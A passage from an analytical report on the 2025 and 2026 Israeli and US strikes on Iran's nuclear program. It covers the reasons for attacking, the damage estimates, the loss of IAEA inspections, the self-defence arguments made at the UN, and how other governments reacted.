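In the attack condition used earlier, p, the probability of a weapon, is the chance that Iran decides to build a bomb multiplied by the chance that it then finishes before anyone can stop it. Suppose both allies put the first chance at 0.4. If they think Iran would finish half the time, p is 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.20. If Iran shortens its route and hides more of it, so that it would finish nine times in ten, p rises to 0.4 × 0.9 = 0.36. With the same invented values as before, an attack is worthwhile only when p is above 0.30, so these changes would make it worthwhile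 even if Iran's leaders were no more likely to decide to build a bomb.

Israel's chief of staff, Eyal Zamir, said that Israel had reached the "point of no return" and had no alternative (Zaken 2025, *What triggered Israel's strike on Iran*). The Economist explains the phrase as the moment after which Israel could no longer stop an Iranian dash for a bomb. Israel also had recent reason not to rely on its intelligence services for warning, because they had failed to foresee the Hamas attack of 7 October 2023.

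Inspections offered only partial reassurance. The IAEA aims to detect the diversion of highly enriched uranium within a month, while Iran needed about a week to make enough weapons-grade uranium for one bomb. In practice, inspectors visited much more often than once a month. They were at Fordow on 10 June and at the pilot enrichment plant at Natanz on 11 June, so Iran would have had trouble hiding the production of weapons-grade uranium at those sites. A secret plant was a more serious worry, but Iran would first have had to supply it with uranium enriched to 60% from stocks that inspectors were checking, or use material the inspectors did not know about.

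The argument from Iran's capability also does not explain why Israel attacked in June. Iran had been within a week or two of breakout for about a year, and another month of enrichment added less than one bomb's worth of material to a stockpile that already held enough for nine. The case for urgency therefore had to rest on the evidence about the weapons group, which the Americans doubted. On 17 June Rafael Grossi, the head of the IAEA, said his agency had seen no proof of a systematic effort to build a bomb.

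The public evidence supports the view, held by both Israel and the United States, that Iran was shortening its route to a weapon. It does not show that Iran had decided to build one or that June was the last chance to prevent it. The deadlines at Osiraq and al-Kibar were also less firm than Israel claimed, but they were at least based on when a reactor would start. For Iran, Israel had to infer the deadline from secret reports about what a few scientists were doing.

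Those reports might have been right, but the political scientist Joshua Rovner pointed out at the time that Israel could also use them to win American support. Rovner (2025), in *Intelligence, Strategy, and the Israeli-Iranian War*, writes that Israel has a long history of sharing secret intelligence with the United States for this purpose. The Economist also raises the risk of confirmation bias, since Netanyahu had been warning about Iran for decades. But it adds that Israel's intelligence agencies, which had opposed him on Iran before, now backed the war.

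### Why Israel attacked when it did

Netanyahu wanted to strike Iran in 2010–2012, but Israel's defence establishment held him back. By 2025 Iran's program was far more advanced, but an attack had also become much easier.

For years, the main deterrent to an Israeli strike on Iran was Hezbollah, Iran's ally in Lebanon, whose rockets could reach Israel from across the border. Daily Alert's *How Israel Decided on the Iran War* (2025), a digest of an Israeli account, describes how this changed. In September 2024, Israel destroyed much of Hezbollah's rocket force and killed its leader, Hassan Nasrallah. In October, after an Iranian missile attack, Israeli aircraft hit air defences across Iran. Trump's election in November encouraged the ministers who favoured a strike. By December, according to the account, Israel's leaders were discussing only when to attack. That month, rebels in Syria overthrew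 Assad, another Iranian ally.

These events lowered C in the attack condition because Iran's allies could do less to retaliate. They also raised d because Israeli aircraft could return to the same targets day after day. A strike that had looked too dangerous in 2012 could therefore look worthwhile in 2025, even if Iran had been no closer to a bomb.

The order of events suggests that opportunity was a major factor. If Israel's leaders had settled on an attack by December 2024, they did so before military intelligence reported on the weapons group in January 2025. The Nightly's *Benjamin Netanyahu decided on Iran war last year* also dates the decision to 2024 and quotes an Israeli official who described a sense of both opportunity and necessity. The two are hard to separate because the first signs of faster weapons work also date from late 2024, and Iran's losses that autumn gave it a stronger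 reason to want a bomb. Israel's military successes may have made Iran both more dangerous and easier to attack.

Israel's opportunity to strike would not last. CSIS notes that Iran had previously restored its S-300 air defences in about seven months. The Jerusalem Post reports that Israel's plans were ready by April 2025, and that its officers expected Iran to double its output of ballistic missiles by the end of the year. Israel had bombed Iran's missile factories in October 2024 and predicted a setback of years, but the factories recovered quickly. Israel took this as a reason to strike again soon, though it was also a reason to doubt predictions about how long the next strike would delay Iran.

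The United States and Iran were still negotiating when Israel attacked. The Jerusalem Strategic Tribune calls the apparent failure of the talks the immediate trigger, and Netanyahu said Iran was only playing for time. During the talks, Colonel Patrick Sullivan of the Modern War Institute had argued that they suggested other ways to deal with the problem. The two sides were far apart on enrichment, but they had been talking for only about two months, and a military plan that was ready in April was a poor reason to think the talks had failed by June.

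### Why the United States joined

American intelligence had concluded before the war that Netanyahu was willing to attack without American support. Israel Hayom (2025), citing a New York Times report, notes that for more than ten years he had backed down whenever Washington refused to help. This time Trump could not count on stopping Israel by withholding support, and could decide only whether to help.

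Israel needed that help mainly because the Fordow enrichment plant was too deep inside a mountain for its bombs to reach. The United States had the GBU-57, a much heavier bomb made for buried targets. If Fordow survived, Iran would still have a working enrichment plant and a large stock of uranium enriched to 60%, and it would have more reason than ever to build a weapon. Before the American attack, The Economist wrote that Trump might decide this was "a job for America".

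Israel's attack also changed the calculation for Washington. Suppose again that p is 0.4 and H is 1,000, that destroying all the main sites would avert half the harm, and that starting the war would bring the United States losses of 250. The benefit is 0.4 × 0.5 × 1,000 = 200, so the United States stays out. Now suppose Israel has already started the war and suppressed Iran's air defences, and its strikes alone avert a fifth of the harm. Destroying Fordow would avert another three-tenths of it, a benefit of 0.4 × 0.3 × 1,000 = 120. If joining now would bring losses of only 100, the United States joins, even though it would not have started the war. These numbers are invented, but they show how an ally that strikes first can draw in a more reluctant partner.

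Trump himself believed that Iran was very close to a bomb and had long insisted that it must not have one. The BESA Center adds a ceasefire as another motive. It says the American and Israeli governments were cooperating closely by June and understood that direct American involvement would probably be the key to making Iran accept one. Rovner warned on 20 June that if Washington took Israel's intelligence at face value, it would give up flexibility and might lose diplomatic leverage.

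The United States attacked early on 22 June, Iranian time. In Trump's first account, reported by Jewish Insider, it dropped bunker-busting bombs on Fordow and fired cruise missiles from submarines at Natanz and Isfahan. The fighting ended two days later.

In 2007 President Bush refused to bomb Syria's reactor because his agencies had only low confidence that it belonged to a weapons program. Trump bombed Iran although his agencies had concluded that it was not building a weapon. Iran was much closer to weapons-grade material than Syria had been, since Syria had neither a running reactor nor a known reprocessing plant. But the two presidents also applied different standards, since Bush wanted evidence of a weapons program, while Trump thought it was enough that Iran could soon build a bomb if it chose to.

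## What the strikes did to Iran's program, June 2025 to late 2026

Soon after the American attack of 22 June 2025, Trump said it had "obliterated" Iran's nuclear facilities. US intelligence analysts first estimated that the attack had delayed the program by only a few months. In February 2026 the United States and Israel attacked Iran again, and one of Trump's main stated reasons was still to prevent an Iranian bomb.

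People who disagree about what the strikes achieved are often measuring different things. They may be looking at the number of facilities destroyed, the estimated time Iran would now need to build a bomb if it chose to, or how much of the program outsiders can still see. Success on one does not guarantee success on the others. Bombing might wreck nearly all of Iran's centrifuges but add little to the time it needs for a bomb if enough enriched uranium survives. It might also end the inspections that would have revealed an attempt to build one.

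### The rival estimates of summer 2025

The estimate of a few months came from the Defense Intelligence Agency (DIA), the Pentagon's intelligence service, which produced it within days and with low confidence. According to an Associated Press story in The Durango Herald, the DIA's analysts thought the bombs had collapsed Fordow's entrance and damaged infrastructure there, but had not destroyed what was underground.

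Other officials soon gave longer estimates. CIA Director John Ratcliffe said on 25 June that the strikes had destroyed several key facilities, which Iran would need years to rebuild. He cited new intelligence from a source that had been reliable before. In early July a Pentagon spokesman put the delay at one to two years, based on internal assessments. Israel's Atomic Energy Commission said that the American strikes had made Fordow inoperable and that the American and Israeli strikes together had set Iran back "many years". It added that the delay could last indefinitely if Iran did not get access to nuclear material.

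The officials explained little of their reasoning, so the estimates are hard to compare. Ratcliffe was talking about rebuilding facilities, which may take a country years even if it could make one bomb much sooner from material it already has. So "a few months" and "years" could both be right. Both accounts of Fordow could also be right, because an underground hall can survive an explosion that breaks the centrifuges inside it. The condition Israel attached to its estimate matters more than the number of years, because nobody had shown that Iran had lost its nuclear material.

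Sixteen months after the strikes, inspectors had still seen no rebuilding. That is much longer than the few months the DIA estimated recovery would take, but it does not prove the DIA wrong, because Iran may not have been trying to recover as fast as it could.

### Damage along the route to a bomb

According to the IAEA's *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement* (June 2026), the June 2025 attacks affected seven facilities that held nuclear material: the three enrichment plants at Natanz and Fordow, and four plants at Isfahan that converted uranium or made fuel. The attacks also damaged an unfinished reactor at Khondab, while thirteen other declared facilities were unaffected.

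*The status of Iran's nuclear programme*, from the European Council on Foreign Relations, a think tank, is the most detailed public account of the damage at each step.

| Step | Damage according to ECFR | What Iran may still have |
|---|---|---|
| Milling ore into concentrate | only mill, at Ardakan, probably destroyed | concentrate it had already made |
| Converting concentrate for enrichment | only plant, at Isfahan, destroyed | the option of a secret replacement |
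| Enrichment | many of about 18,000 running centrifuges probably destroyed | nearly 4,000 idle machines, perhaps others it never declared |
| Making uranium metal | main plant, at Isfahan, destroyed | small laboratories elsewhere |
| Testing explosives | a test vessel at Taleghan 2 probably pierced | experience from earlier tests |
| Scientific work | an estimated 11–20 scientists killed | other scientists it has trained |

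Losing the mill and the conversion plant matters mainly if Iran has to start again from ore. Its 440.9 kg of uranium enriched to 60% is already in the chemical form that centrifuges use, so Iran could skip both steps for its first bombs. The other losses would slow even a bomb made from that stockpile, but ECFR thinks Iran could replace the metal plant reasonably quickly and build another test vessel. It expects the deaths of the scientists to disrupt research and make it harder to recruit and train successors, though it thinks bombing cannot eliminate Iran's knowledge.

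Estimates of the centrifuge losses differ. *June strikes destroyed 22,000 Iranian centrifuges, think tank says* (Iran International, 2025) reports that the Institute for Science and International Security, a Washington research group, concluded that the strikes had knocked out nearly 22,000 machines. The institute saw "no identifiable route" to weapons-grade uranium at the bombed plants. ECFR counts about the same total, with 18,000 machines running and nearly 4,000 idle, but thinks Iran might salvage some of the idle ones, which were less vulnerable to blast.

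As long as Iran has its uranium enriched to 60%, the number of broken centrifuges is a poor guide to how long it would need for a bomb, because most of the enrichment work is already done. By the earlier calculation, making weapons-grade uranium takes about 86 times as much work from natural uranium as from uranium at 60%. If Iran had lost 99 of every 100 centrifuges and all its machines were alike, the remaining 1% could still produce weapons-grade uranium from the 60% material about 86% as fast as the whole original set could from natural uranium. Iran would need a place to run the surviving centrifuges and access to the stockpile.

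### Where the uranium is

Iran probably still has most of the uranium. In October 2025 Rafael Grossi, the head of the IAEA, said most of it remained at Isfahan and Fordow, with some at Natanz. According to Israel National News, the attacks had massively damaged those sites but largely spared the uranium. In March 2026 Grossi said the agency believed a significant amount was in a tunnel complex at Isfahan. ECFR describes this material as largely trapped since the bombing.

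Iran could still dig the uranium out. US intelligence agencies watch the site and say they have high confidence they could detect and respond to an attempt, according to ECFR. Western governments would find it very hard to remove the uranium safely without Iran's cooperation.

Iran may also have moved some of the uranium before the strikes. When they started in June 2025, Iran wrote to the IAEA about "special measures" it had taken to protect its uranium and machinery, and promised to explain them later (the Arms Control Association's *Is There a Way to Rebuild IAEA Safeguards in Iran?* quotes the message). The measures could have been anything from sealing tunnel entrances to hiding uranium at another site.

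Small gaps in the accounting could hide enough material for a bomb. In October 2025 Grossi put the stockpile at roughly 400 kg, about 41 kg less than the IAEA's estimate for June. He was probably rounding, but 41 kg is almost exactly the amount the agency considers enough for one bomb. Inspectors would have to measure the material to rule out a loss of that size.

Satellite images leave the same doubt. In February 2026 the IAEA told Iran that it had seen regular vehicle traffic at the entrance to the Isfahan tunnels, and asked to check the uranium there. It repeated the request in November for the same reason. The Arms Control Association's *Trump Casts Doubt on Iran Talks* (2026) suggests that the agency worries Iran could be moving uranium towards the new enrichment plant at Isfahan, which Iran declared the day before the first Israeli attack.

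Nobody outside Iran is known to have seen that plant. Diplomats told Reuters they believed it was in the same tunnel network as the uranium, although a senior diplomat said its location and condition were still unknown. The Institute for Science and International Security also places it in the tunnels and thinks the bombing damaged them heavily. Iran has told the IAEA only that the plant was "subjected to" attack. In its 13 November 2026 report, the agency said it did not know whether the plant contained nuclear material.

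If the plant is in the tunnels and has working centrifuges, Iran has both its uranium and a place to enrich it under one mountain. A wrecked or empty hall would add little to the danger.

### The war that began in February 2026

The United States and Iran resumed indirect talks in Geneva in February 2026, with Oman mediating and Grossi present as an adviser. Iran was considering sending half its highly enriched uranium abroad and diluting the rest, according to Reuters' *Trump curiosity, Araqchi defiance shape Thursday's US-Iran nuclear talks narrative*. But during the 26 February round, Iranian state television reported that the government rejected sending uranium abroad and would keep enriching.

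Oman's foreign minister nevertheless described "significant progress" that day and said that technical talks would follow in Vienna the next week, according to KIOS's *U.S.-Iran nuclear talks wrap up with no announcement of a deal* (2026). The United States and Israel attacked on 28 February, the second time in less than nine months that they had started bombing with another meeting already planned.

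Trump said he had gone to war to stop Iran from having a nuclear weapon. NDTV's *Iran Has Not Reconstructed Bombed Nuclear Sites* (2026) reports that his secretary of state, Marco Rubio, gave two more reasons: Washington had to act before Israel struck Iran and provoked retaliation against Americans, and Iran was building missiles and drones as a "shield" for its nuclear program. Rubio's first reason implies that an ally's plans drew in the United States, as Israel's had in June 2025.

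On the public evidence, the nuclear danger was less urgent than before the first attack. In written testimony to Congress in 2026, Tulsi Gabbard, then director of national intelligence, said that the June 2025 strikes had "obliterated" Iran's enrichment program and that Iran had made no effort to rebuild it. NDTV reported that most experts thought Iran was years from a weapon.

A few days before the war, Trump's envoy Steve Witkoff made the much more alarming claim that Iran was "probably a week away" from having bomb-making material. General Kurilla had given a similar figure in June 2025, but Iran then had running centrifuges and access to its uranium. By February 2026 its known enrichment plants were out of action and much of the uranium lay behind blocked tunnels. Witkoff could have been right only if Iran had a working plant that nobody had found and enough highly enriched uranium to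 supply it.

Reports conflict over which nuclear sites the attackers hit in 2026. Using satellite images and messages from Iran, the IAEA identified damage to the entrance buildings of the main enrichment plant at Natanz and to other buildings there. It also found damage to a structure about 350 metres from the reactor at the Bushehr power station, and severe damage to a plant at Khondab that made heavy water, which some reactors use to slow neutrons. La Nouvelle Tribune (2026) writes that Fordow and Isfahan were also hit again, but the IAEA's June report mentions no new damage at either site.

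The agency's account, which gives dates and locations, suggests that the second war did much less damage to Iran's nuclear plants than the first, though the agency could have missed damage underground. The enrichment plant at Natanz was already not operating, and the reactor at Khondab was unfinished. But the new attacks killed Ali Khamenei, the supreme leader. American analysts had been trying to predict whether he would decide to build a bomb.

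Iran fired missiles and drones at Israel and American bases and closed the Strait of Hormuz, a major shipping route. Xinhua's *Iran's FM says diplomacy still possible if U.S. shows seriousness* (2026) dates a ceasefire to 8 April and a memorandum on ending the war to 18 June. Iran and the United States had until 17 August to agree on the nuclear program and the removal of sanctions, but made too little progress.

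The Arms Control Association writes that the memorandum ended the war, but Iranian officials speak as if the war is still going on. In early December a naval commander said the strait was still closed and promised to break an American blockade.

Diplomacy has continued off and on. On 9 November, CNN's *US and Iran are quietly negotiating as Middle East remains on edge* (Salem, 2026) reported that Trump was giving his clearest sign yet that diplomacy could avert more fighting. Three days later, Trump said the United States did not need a deal and moved Vice President JD Vance from the negotiations to domestic work. On 5 December, Iran's foreign minister, Abbas Araghchi, said talks could resume if the United States was serious.

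Trump had repeatedly said he was considering new strikes after the midterm elections in November. The Arms Control Association thinks he is unlikely to order them because both parties would object. Trump's vice president blamed the Republicans' election losses on the war.

### What inspectors can no longer check

Before June 2025, IAEA inspectors visited Iranian facilities almost every day, according to Asharq Al-Awsat's *«الطاقة الذرية» قلقة من منشأة تخصيب مجهولة الموقع في أصفهان* (2026). The agency stopped inspections when the first attack began, and by the end of June it had decided to withdraw its staff from the country. On 2 July, Iran's president signed a law suspending cooperation.

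Inspectors returned to Bushehr in late August, and in September Grossi and Araghchi agreed in Cairo on how to restart inspections everywhere, including at the bombed sites. Iran declared the agreement over on 20 November 2025, the day the IAEA's Board of Governors passed a resolution demanding information about Iran's uranium and centrifuges.

Inspections continued, and by 27 February 2026, the day before the second war, the agency had visited twelve of the thirteen undamaged facilities at least once since the June attacks. The thirteenth, a power station in early construction, held no nuclear material. Iran had let no inspectors into the bombed sites. After the war began, the agency lost access to every facility except Bushehr, and it had not regained access as of November 2026. The 2026 attacks therefore ended the agency's access to facilities that neither round of bombing is known to have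 hit.

Iran gives several reasons for keeping inspectors out. In February 2026 it told the agency that "acts of aggression" and continuing threats had made normal inspections legally untenable. On 15 November a deputy foreign minister, Kazem Gharibabadi, said Iran would not give access to the facilities until the United States and Israel had permanently ended the war and Iran's conditions were met. He also suspected that the agency wanted to find out how well American weapons had worked.

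Gharibabadi has reason to be wary whatever the inspectors' motives, because an inspection of Fordow or the Isfahan tunnels could show the attackers what they had missed. But Iran's safeguards agreement is still in force, and Grossi has told Iran that it cannot make inspections conditional on an end to the threats. He also rejects the argument that war makes the work too dangerous, since his staff have kept inspecting nuclear sites in Ukraine, according to The Jerusalem Post.

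On 27 October 2026 Grossi told the UN Security Council that the IAEA had seen no activity since June 2025 to repair or rebuild the damaged facilities (Business Standard's *Iran hasn't tried to repair nuclear sites hit in US strikes* (2026)). The Council was meeting because the IAEA's Board had referred Iran to it in September. His statement covers only repair and rebuilding at those facilities, so it does not establish that Iran has stopped its nuclear program.

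Grossi was talking only about damaged sites. His agency has no access to them and relies heavily on satellite images. In February 2026 those images had shown work at Natanz and Fordow, but the agency could not determine its purpose. Iran could also rebuild elsewhere. The Institute for Science and International Security has pointed to Pickaxe Mountain, a tunnel complex linked to Iran's enrichment program, as a possible site for making or running centrifuges.

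The agency also does not know how many centrifuges Iran has, because Iran still keeps it out of the workshops that make them. Europa Press' *El OIEA no ve indicios de que Irán haya reconstruido* (2026) reports that Grossi told the Council that nothing could replace access to the facilities.

In its November report, the IAEA could not conclude that all of Iran's declared nuclear material had remained in peaceful use, according to Hürriyet Daily News. The agency can no longer give the assurance that inspections are supposed to provide, either for the 440.9 kg or for the roughly 8,600 kg of less enriched uranium that it had counted before the war, though this does not mean it had found a diversion.

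### A longer delay with less warning

The strikes almost certainly lengthened the time Iran would need to build a bomb, if only because it must now find or build a working enrichment plant. Whether other countries are safer also depends on how soon they would notice an attempt, because they would have only the time left before Iran finished the bomb to respond.

Suppose, with invented but plausible numbers, that Iran needed six months before the attacks and that inspectors would have noticed within one. Other governments would have had five months to respond. Now suppose the strikes tripled the time Iran needs, to 18 months. If Iran has to dig its uranium out at Isfahan and satellites detect the digging after two months, other governments would have 16 months to respond. But if Iran hid some uranium elsewhere and can enrich it in an unknown plant, they may find out only after 15 months, which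 would leave them three months, less than before the strikes.

The value of the delay therefore depends heavily on whether nearly all the highly enriched uranium is still under Isfahan. American intelligence agencies are confident that they would notice an attempt to retrieve it, and digging out blocked tunnels would be hard to hide. But surveillance of Isfahan would not detect uranium that Iran had already taken elsewhere, and vehicle traffic at the entrance is difficult to interpret when no inspector can count the containers inside.

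Less visibility can also make another attack more likely. In Debs and Monteiro's model of preventive war, a state strikes without proof when it cannot see whether its rival is arming. Attacks that drive out inspectors add to that uncertainty. The 2026 war partly fits the model, since the attackers could not account for the uranium and nobody had publicly shown that Iran was rebuilding. But Israel's plans and Iran's missiles were also among the stated reasons, so the loss of inspections may have had little to do with the decision.

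### Whether Iran has decided to build a bomb

No public evidence shows that Iran has decided since June 2025 to build a bomb. Gabbard saw no attempt to restore enrichment, and in October 2025 Grossi said that Iran did not appear to be enriching uranium, although the IAEA had detected new movement at its nuclear sites (Amiri 2025, *IAEA chief says Iran isn't actively enriching uranium*). In February 2026 Iran was willing to consider giving up some of its uranium, which suggests that it valued the stockpile at least partly for bargaining. This evidence is weaker than it would be with inspectors in the country, and most of it dates from before the second war or soon after it began.

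The second war may have changed Iran's calculations about building a bomb. American analysts believed that Khamenei had kept the weapons program suspended. His successors are not bound by that decision, and they have seen the United States and Israel attack twice while Iran had no bomb. That gives them a stronger reason to want one, but also a reason to fear that any attempt would bring a third attack.

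In November 2025 Amir Hayat-Moghaddam, a member of the Iranian parliament's national security committee, said that leaving the Non-Proliferation Treaty was "on the table", according to Iran International. A year later Iran was still in the treaty, and its foreign ministry insisted it was meeting its obligations. Staying in is only modest evidence of restraint, because Iraq also stayed in while it built a secret weapons program after Osiraq. A state must give three months' notice before leaving, so a government that wanted to build a bomb in secret would have good reason to stay in.

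## How law and other states answered the strikes on Iran

Iran calls both rounds of bombing acts of aggression. Israel and the United States say they acted in self-defence, and both wrote to the Security Council to explain why. Other governments therefore had a legal argument to accept or reject, which they did not have after al-Kibar or Stuxnet.

### The letters of June 2025

Israel's foreign minister, Gideon Sa'ar, defended the attack four days after it began, in a letter attached to *Identical letters dated 17 June 2025 from the Permanent Representative of Israel* (Danon, 2025). He called Iran's nuclear and missile programs an "existential and imminent threat" and said Israel also wanted to prevent imminent attacks by Iran's missiles and its allied armed groups. He called the operation a last resort, launched in the "last window of opportunity" to keep Iran from getting nuclear weapons.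 He also wrote of an "ongoing armed conflict", citing the hundreds of missiles Iran had fired at Israel in April and October 2024 and its support for Hezbollah, Hamas and the Houthis.

Sa'ar's letter did not mention Article 51 of the UN Charter, and Orakhelashvili (2025), in *Legal debate on the conflict between Israel and Iran*, found it "rather sparse on legal detail". The vagueness let Israel keep two defences open: that it faced an imminent attack, or that a war was already under way. The first would require Israel to say what attack it expected and roughly when, while under the second it could argue that it did not need to. Israel's UN ambassador, Danny Danon, had already confused matters by telling the Council that this was a "preventative strike", according to ICIR's *Are Israel's actions in Iran illegal?* Most international lawyers think preventive strikes are unlawful.

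The United States made a narrower case. On the day of the US attack, Shea (2025), in *Remarks by Ambassador Dorothy Shea at a UNSC Briefing*, invoked collective self-defence, which means helping another state that has a right to defend itself. She repeated the claim five days later, after the fighting had stopped, in the US Mission to the United Nations' *Letter dated 27 June 2025 from the Chargé d'affaires a.i.* (2025). She wrote that the United States had acted only against Iran's nuclear program and that peaceful measures were exhausted. She called Israel's attack the "latest stage" of an existing armed conflict, and did not claim that Iran was about to attack anyone.

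The American argument therefore depends heavily on the Israeli one. If Israel had no right to bomb Iran, the United States had no right to help, unless it could show that it was itself responding to an Iranian attack. Shea mentioned earlier attacks on American forces by Iran and militias it backed, but mainly to show how dangerous an Iranian bomb would be.

### The case for the 2026 war

The United States wrote to the Council again ten days after the second war began. The US Mission to the United Nations' *Letter dated 10 March 2026 from the Permanent Representative* (2026) gives a longer list of aims: to protect American forces in the region, keep commerce moving through the Strait of Hormuz, and defend Israel and other allies. It also accuses Iran of expanding its missile production to shield an effort to rebuild its nuclear program. Keeping the strait open cannot explain why the war began,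 because Iran closed it only after the bombing started. The claim about rebuilding is hard to reconcile with the US director of national intelligence's testimony that Iran had made no effort to restore enrichment.

Sa'ar wrote to the Council the same day, arguing that without immediate action Iran's capabilities "would soon have reached a stage" where Israel could no longer defend itself effectively (quoted in Meletis, 2026, *The attack on Iran at the UN*). This was the second time in less than nine months that Israel had claimed to be facing its last chance to act. Israel could reply that its first attack had created the second chance by delaying Iran. But on that reasoning a state could justify bombing a program again each time it began to recover.

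The fullest official defence is the US State Department's *Operation Epic Fury and International Law* (2026), a memorandum its legal adviser, Reed Rubinstein, published on 21 April, almost two months after the war began. He writes that the United States "does not rely on a theory of imminence" because it and Israel had already been in an armed conflict with Iran for years, or at least since June 2025, which would mean that the February attack only resumed a war.

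### Whether an Iranian attack was imminent

Nicholas Tsagourias, a professor of international law at Sheffield, made the best case that the threat from Iran was imminent in an article for the Lieber Institute during the June 2025 war. He defends the widest reading of imminence, arguing that closeness in time is a poor test when the weapons are nuclear. He would judge imminence by how severe the attack would be, how capable the enemy is, whether it has attacked before, and whether the defending state will have another chance to act.

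On these tests Israel's case is fairly strong. Iran had fired on Israel twice in 2024, and its leaders spoke openly of Israel's destruction. IAEA head Rafael Grossi said in April 2025 that Iran was "months, not years" from a weapon. Tsagourias also cites a 1996 opinion in which the International Court of Justice recognised every state's right to survival. He accepts that most of Israel's evidence was secret, but thinks nobody should reject a claim just because a government cannot publish its intelligence.

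His reading of imminence draws on principles published by Chatham House, a British research institute, and by the lawyer Daniel Bethlehem, and he notes that Britain, Australia and the United States have adopted it. But a government can accept this test without agreeing that Israel met it. Bethlehem's version still requires "a reasonable and objective basis" for concluding that an attack is imminent, and includes the probability of the attack as a factor.

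The argument is weakest on probability. Iran would have had to decide to build a bomb, finish it, and then decide to use it against a country that could retaliate with nuclear weapons of its own. In *Indefensible* (Just Security, 2025), the legal scholar Adil Haque calls the idea that Iran would knowingly bring about its own destruction "delusional". That may be too confident, since nobody can be sure how a future Iranian government would behave. But Israel had to show that an attack was coming, and American intelligence agencies did not think Iran had even decided to build a bomb.

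Secrecy doesn't remove this burden. The Carnegie Endowment (2026) points out that Article 51 requires the state that uses force to justify it. If other states must accept an attacker's word about its intelligence, they cannot tell a mistaken attack from a justified one. Israel also claimed that Iran was about to launch conventional missiles. Such an attack would count as imminent even on a fairly strict reading, but Haque found no evidence for the claim in Sa'ar's letter.

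The 1996 opinion also does little to help Israel. In that opinion, the court declined to treat possession of nuclear weapons as an unlawful threat in itself, as a reply to Rubinstein in Just Security's *On the State Department Memorandum "Operation Epic Fury and International Law"* (2026) notes, and Iran did not possess any.

### Whether a war was already under way

The Israeli law professors Amichai Cohen and Yuval Shany argue in Just Security's *A New War or a New Stage in an Ongoing War* (2025) that Israel and Iran had probably been at war since October 2023. They agree that Israel could not lawfully attack Iran over a distant threat, but they think this is the wrong question for two states already at war. Groups that Iran armed had been attacking Israel for 20 months, and the Houthis and Hamas were still firing rockets almost daily. Iran had attacked Israel directly in April and October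 2024 in connection with the same fighting, and its generals kept promising a third attack. Cohen and Shany think it artificial to treat each exchange as a separate war that ended when the missiles stopped.

They think that a state at war, Israel included, must keep showing throughout the war that its use of force is necessary and proportionate to its defence. But they would let a state already defending itself act earlier against a growing danger than a state at peace could, arguing that nobody expects an army in the middle of a war to wait for the enemy's next offensive. They also reject the objection that the strikes were unlawful because bombing might not stop Iran's program. They point out that Poland had every right to resist Germany in 1939, though it was certain to lose.

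Haque answers that they confuse two bodies of law. An "armed conflict" triggers the rules on how to fight, which protect prisoners and civilians. Lawyers define it broadly so that those protections apply early and last through lulls, and capturing a single soldier may be enough to start one. An "armed attack" gives a state the right to use force in self-defence, and lawyers define it narrowly so that the ban on force keeps its meaning. Haque adds that if an ongoing armed conflict were enough to permit an attack, Iran could lawfully have bombed Israel on 12 June.

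He also thinks this argument doesn't justify Israel's choice of targets. Houthi missiles from Yemen might justify attacks on the Houthis, or on Iran's supply lines to them, but he cannot see how they justify bombing an enrichment plant. The two Iranian barrages in 2024 each followed Israeli attacks on Iranian officials or allies, so it is unclear which side was defending itself.

Cohen and Shany argue persuasively that Israel and Iran were in some kind of continuing conflict in June 2025. The case is stronger than the similar one Israel made about Iraq in 1981, when the two countries had not been fighting. But a conflict does not by itself make every escalation defensive, and they admit that proportionality is the harder question. Israel greatly expanded the war at a time when its enemies were firing less than before.

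The argument is weaker for the February 2026 strikes. Rubinstein applies a test from the International Committee of the Red Cross, under which a conflict ends only when military operations have generally stopped and fighting is unlikely to resume. He says the June ceasefire was too unstable to meet it. But he identifies no Iranian attack on Israel or the United States between that ceasefire and the February strikes. Trump had declared an "Official END" to the June war, and in October the State Department listed it among eight wars he had ended. The Red Cross test also comes from the law on how wars are fought, and was not meant to determine whether a state may resume using force.

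Rubinstein goes further than Cohen and Shany by claiming that a state in an ongoing conflict need not keep showing that its use of force is necessary and proportionate. He cites Brian Egan, one of his predecessors, who said in 2016 that a state need not reassess whether an attack is imminent before each operation against an armed group. As his critic in Just Security notes, Egan was talking about imminence, and the US government wrote in the same year that necessity and proportionality could still limit force in an ongoing conflict. Rubinstein adds that the 2026 attacks would meet both requirements anyway, perhaps because his broader claim has so little support.

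### Last resort

Israel and the United States both said that diplomacy had failed, although another round of talks was planned when each war began. Cohen and Shany note that Trump's 60-day deadline for a deal had expired before the first attack. The expired deadline shows that Trump had lost patience, but not that an agreement was impossible. The United States had also abandoned the 2015 agreement, so it bore some responsibility for the lack of a peaceful alternative.

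The reply to Rubinstein raises a more basic objection, that the talks were about Iran's nuclear program rather than an imminent Iranian attack. Failed talks can help show that force is necessary once a state has a right to defend itself, but they cannot create that right, because refusing a demand to stop enriching uranium is not an attack.

### How other governments reacted

In June 2025 the sharpest criticism came from governments in the Middle East and the wider Muslim world. The United Arab Emirates, Egypt and Saudi Arabia all condemned Israel's attack, though none of them supports Iran's nuclear program. Völkerrechtsblog, a German blog on international law, quotes a joint statement by the 57 members of the Organization of Islamic Cooperation, equal to more than a quarter of the UN's 193 members, calling the attack a "flagrant violation" of the UN Charter.

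The United States, Germany, France and Australia explicitly or implicitly supported Israel's right to defend itself but did not explain the legal basis for their support, according to another article on Völkerrechtsblog. Every state has a right to self-defence, so affirming Israel's is uncontroversial. These governments mostly did not say whether that right covered bombing Iran's nuclear plants on 13 June.

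According to Haque, several members of the Security Council called the attack illegal at its emergency meeting, while others asked for de-escalation and a return to talks. He reads the second group as implying that the attack was unnecessary. That reading goes too far, because those members avoided the legal question, and a government can want a war to stop without having decided whether it was lawful.

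Reactions to the 2026 war were divided too. *Yes, Israel's war with Iran is legal*, from the Israeli policy institute JPPI, concedes that several European leaders and Vladimir Putin called the war illegal. Lawyers were much less divided. Marko Milanovic, who had called the June 2025 attack "almost certainly illegal", called the 2026 strikes "manifestly illegal", according to Common Dreams. More than 100 international law experts signed a letter saying that the American strikes broke the UN Charter, according to Globeistan's *Over 100 international law experts warn*.

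Iran's retaliation complicated the politics. During the first war, Iran's Mission to the United Nations claimed a right of self-defence in its *Letter dated 16 June 2025 from the Permanent Representative* (2025). That claim was basically sound if Israel's attack was unlawful. In 2026, however, Iran also struck countries in the region that had taken no part in the attack. Haque, who had condemned Israel and the United States, concluded that Iran had broken the Charter too.

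### The Security Council and the return of sanctions

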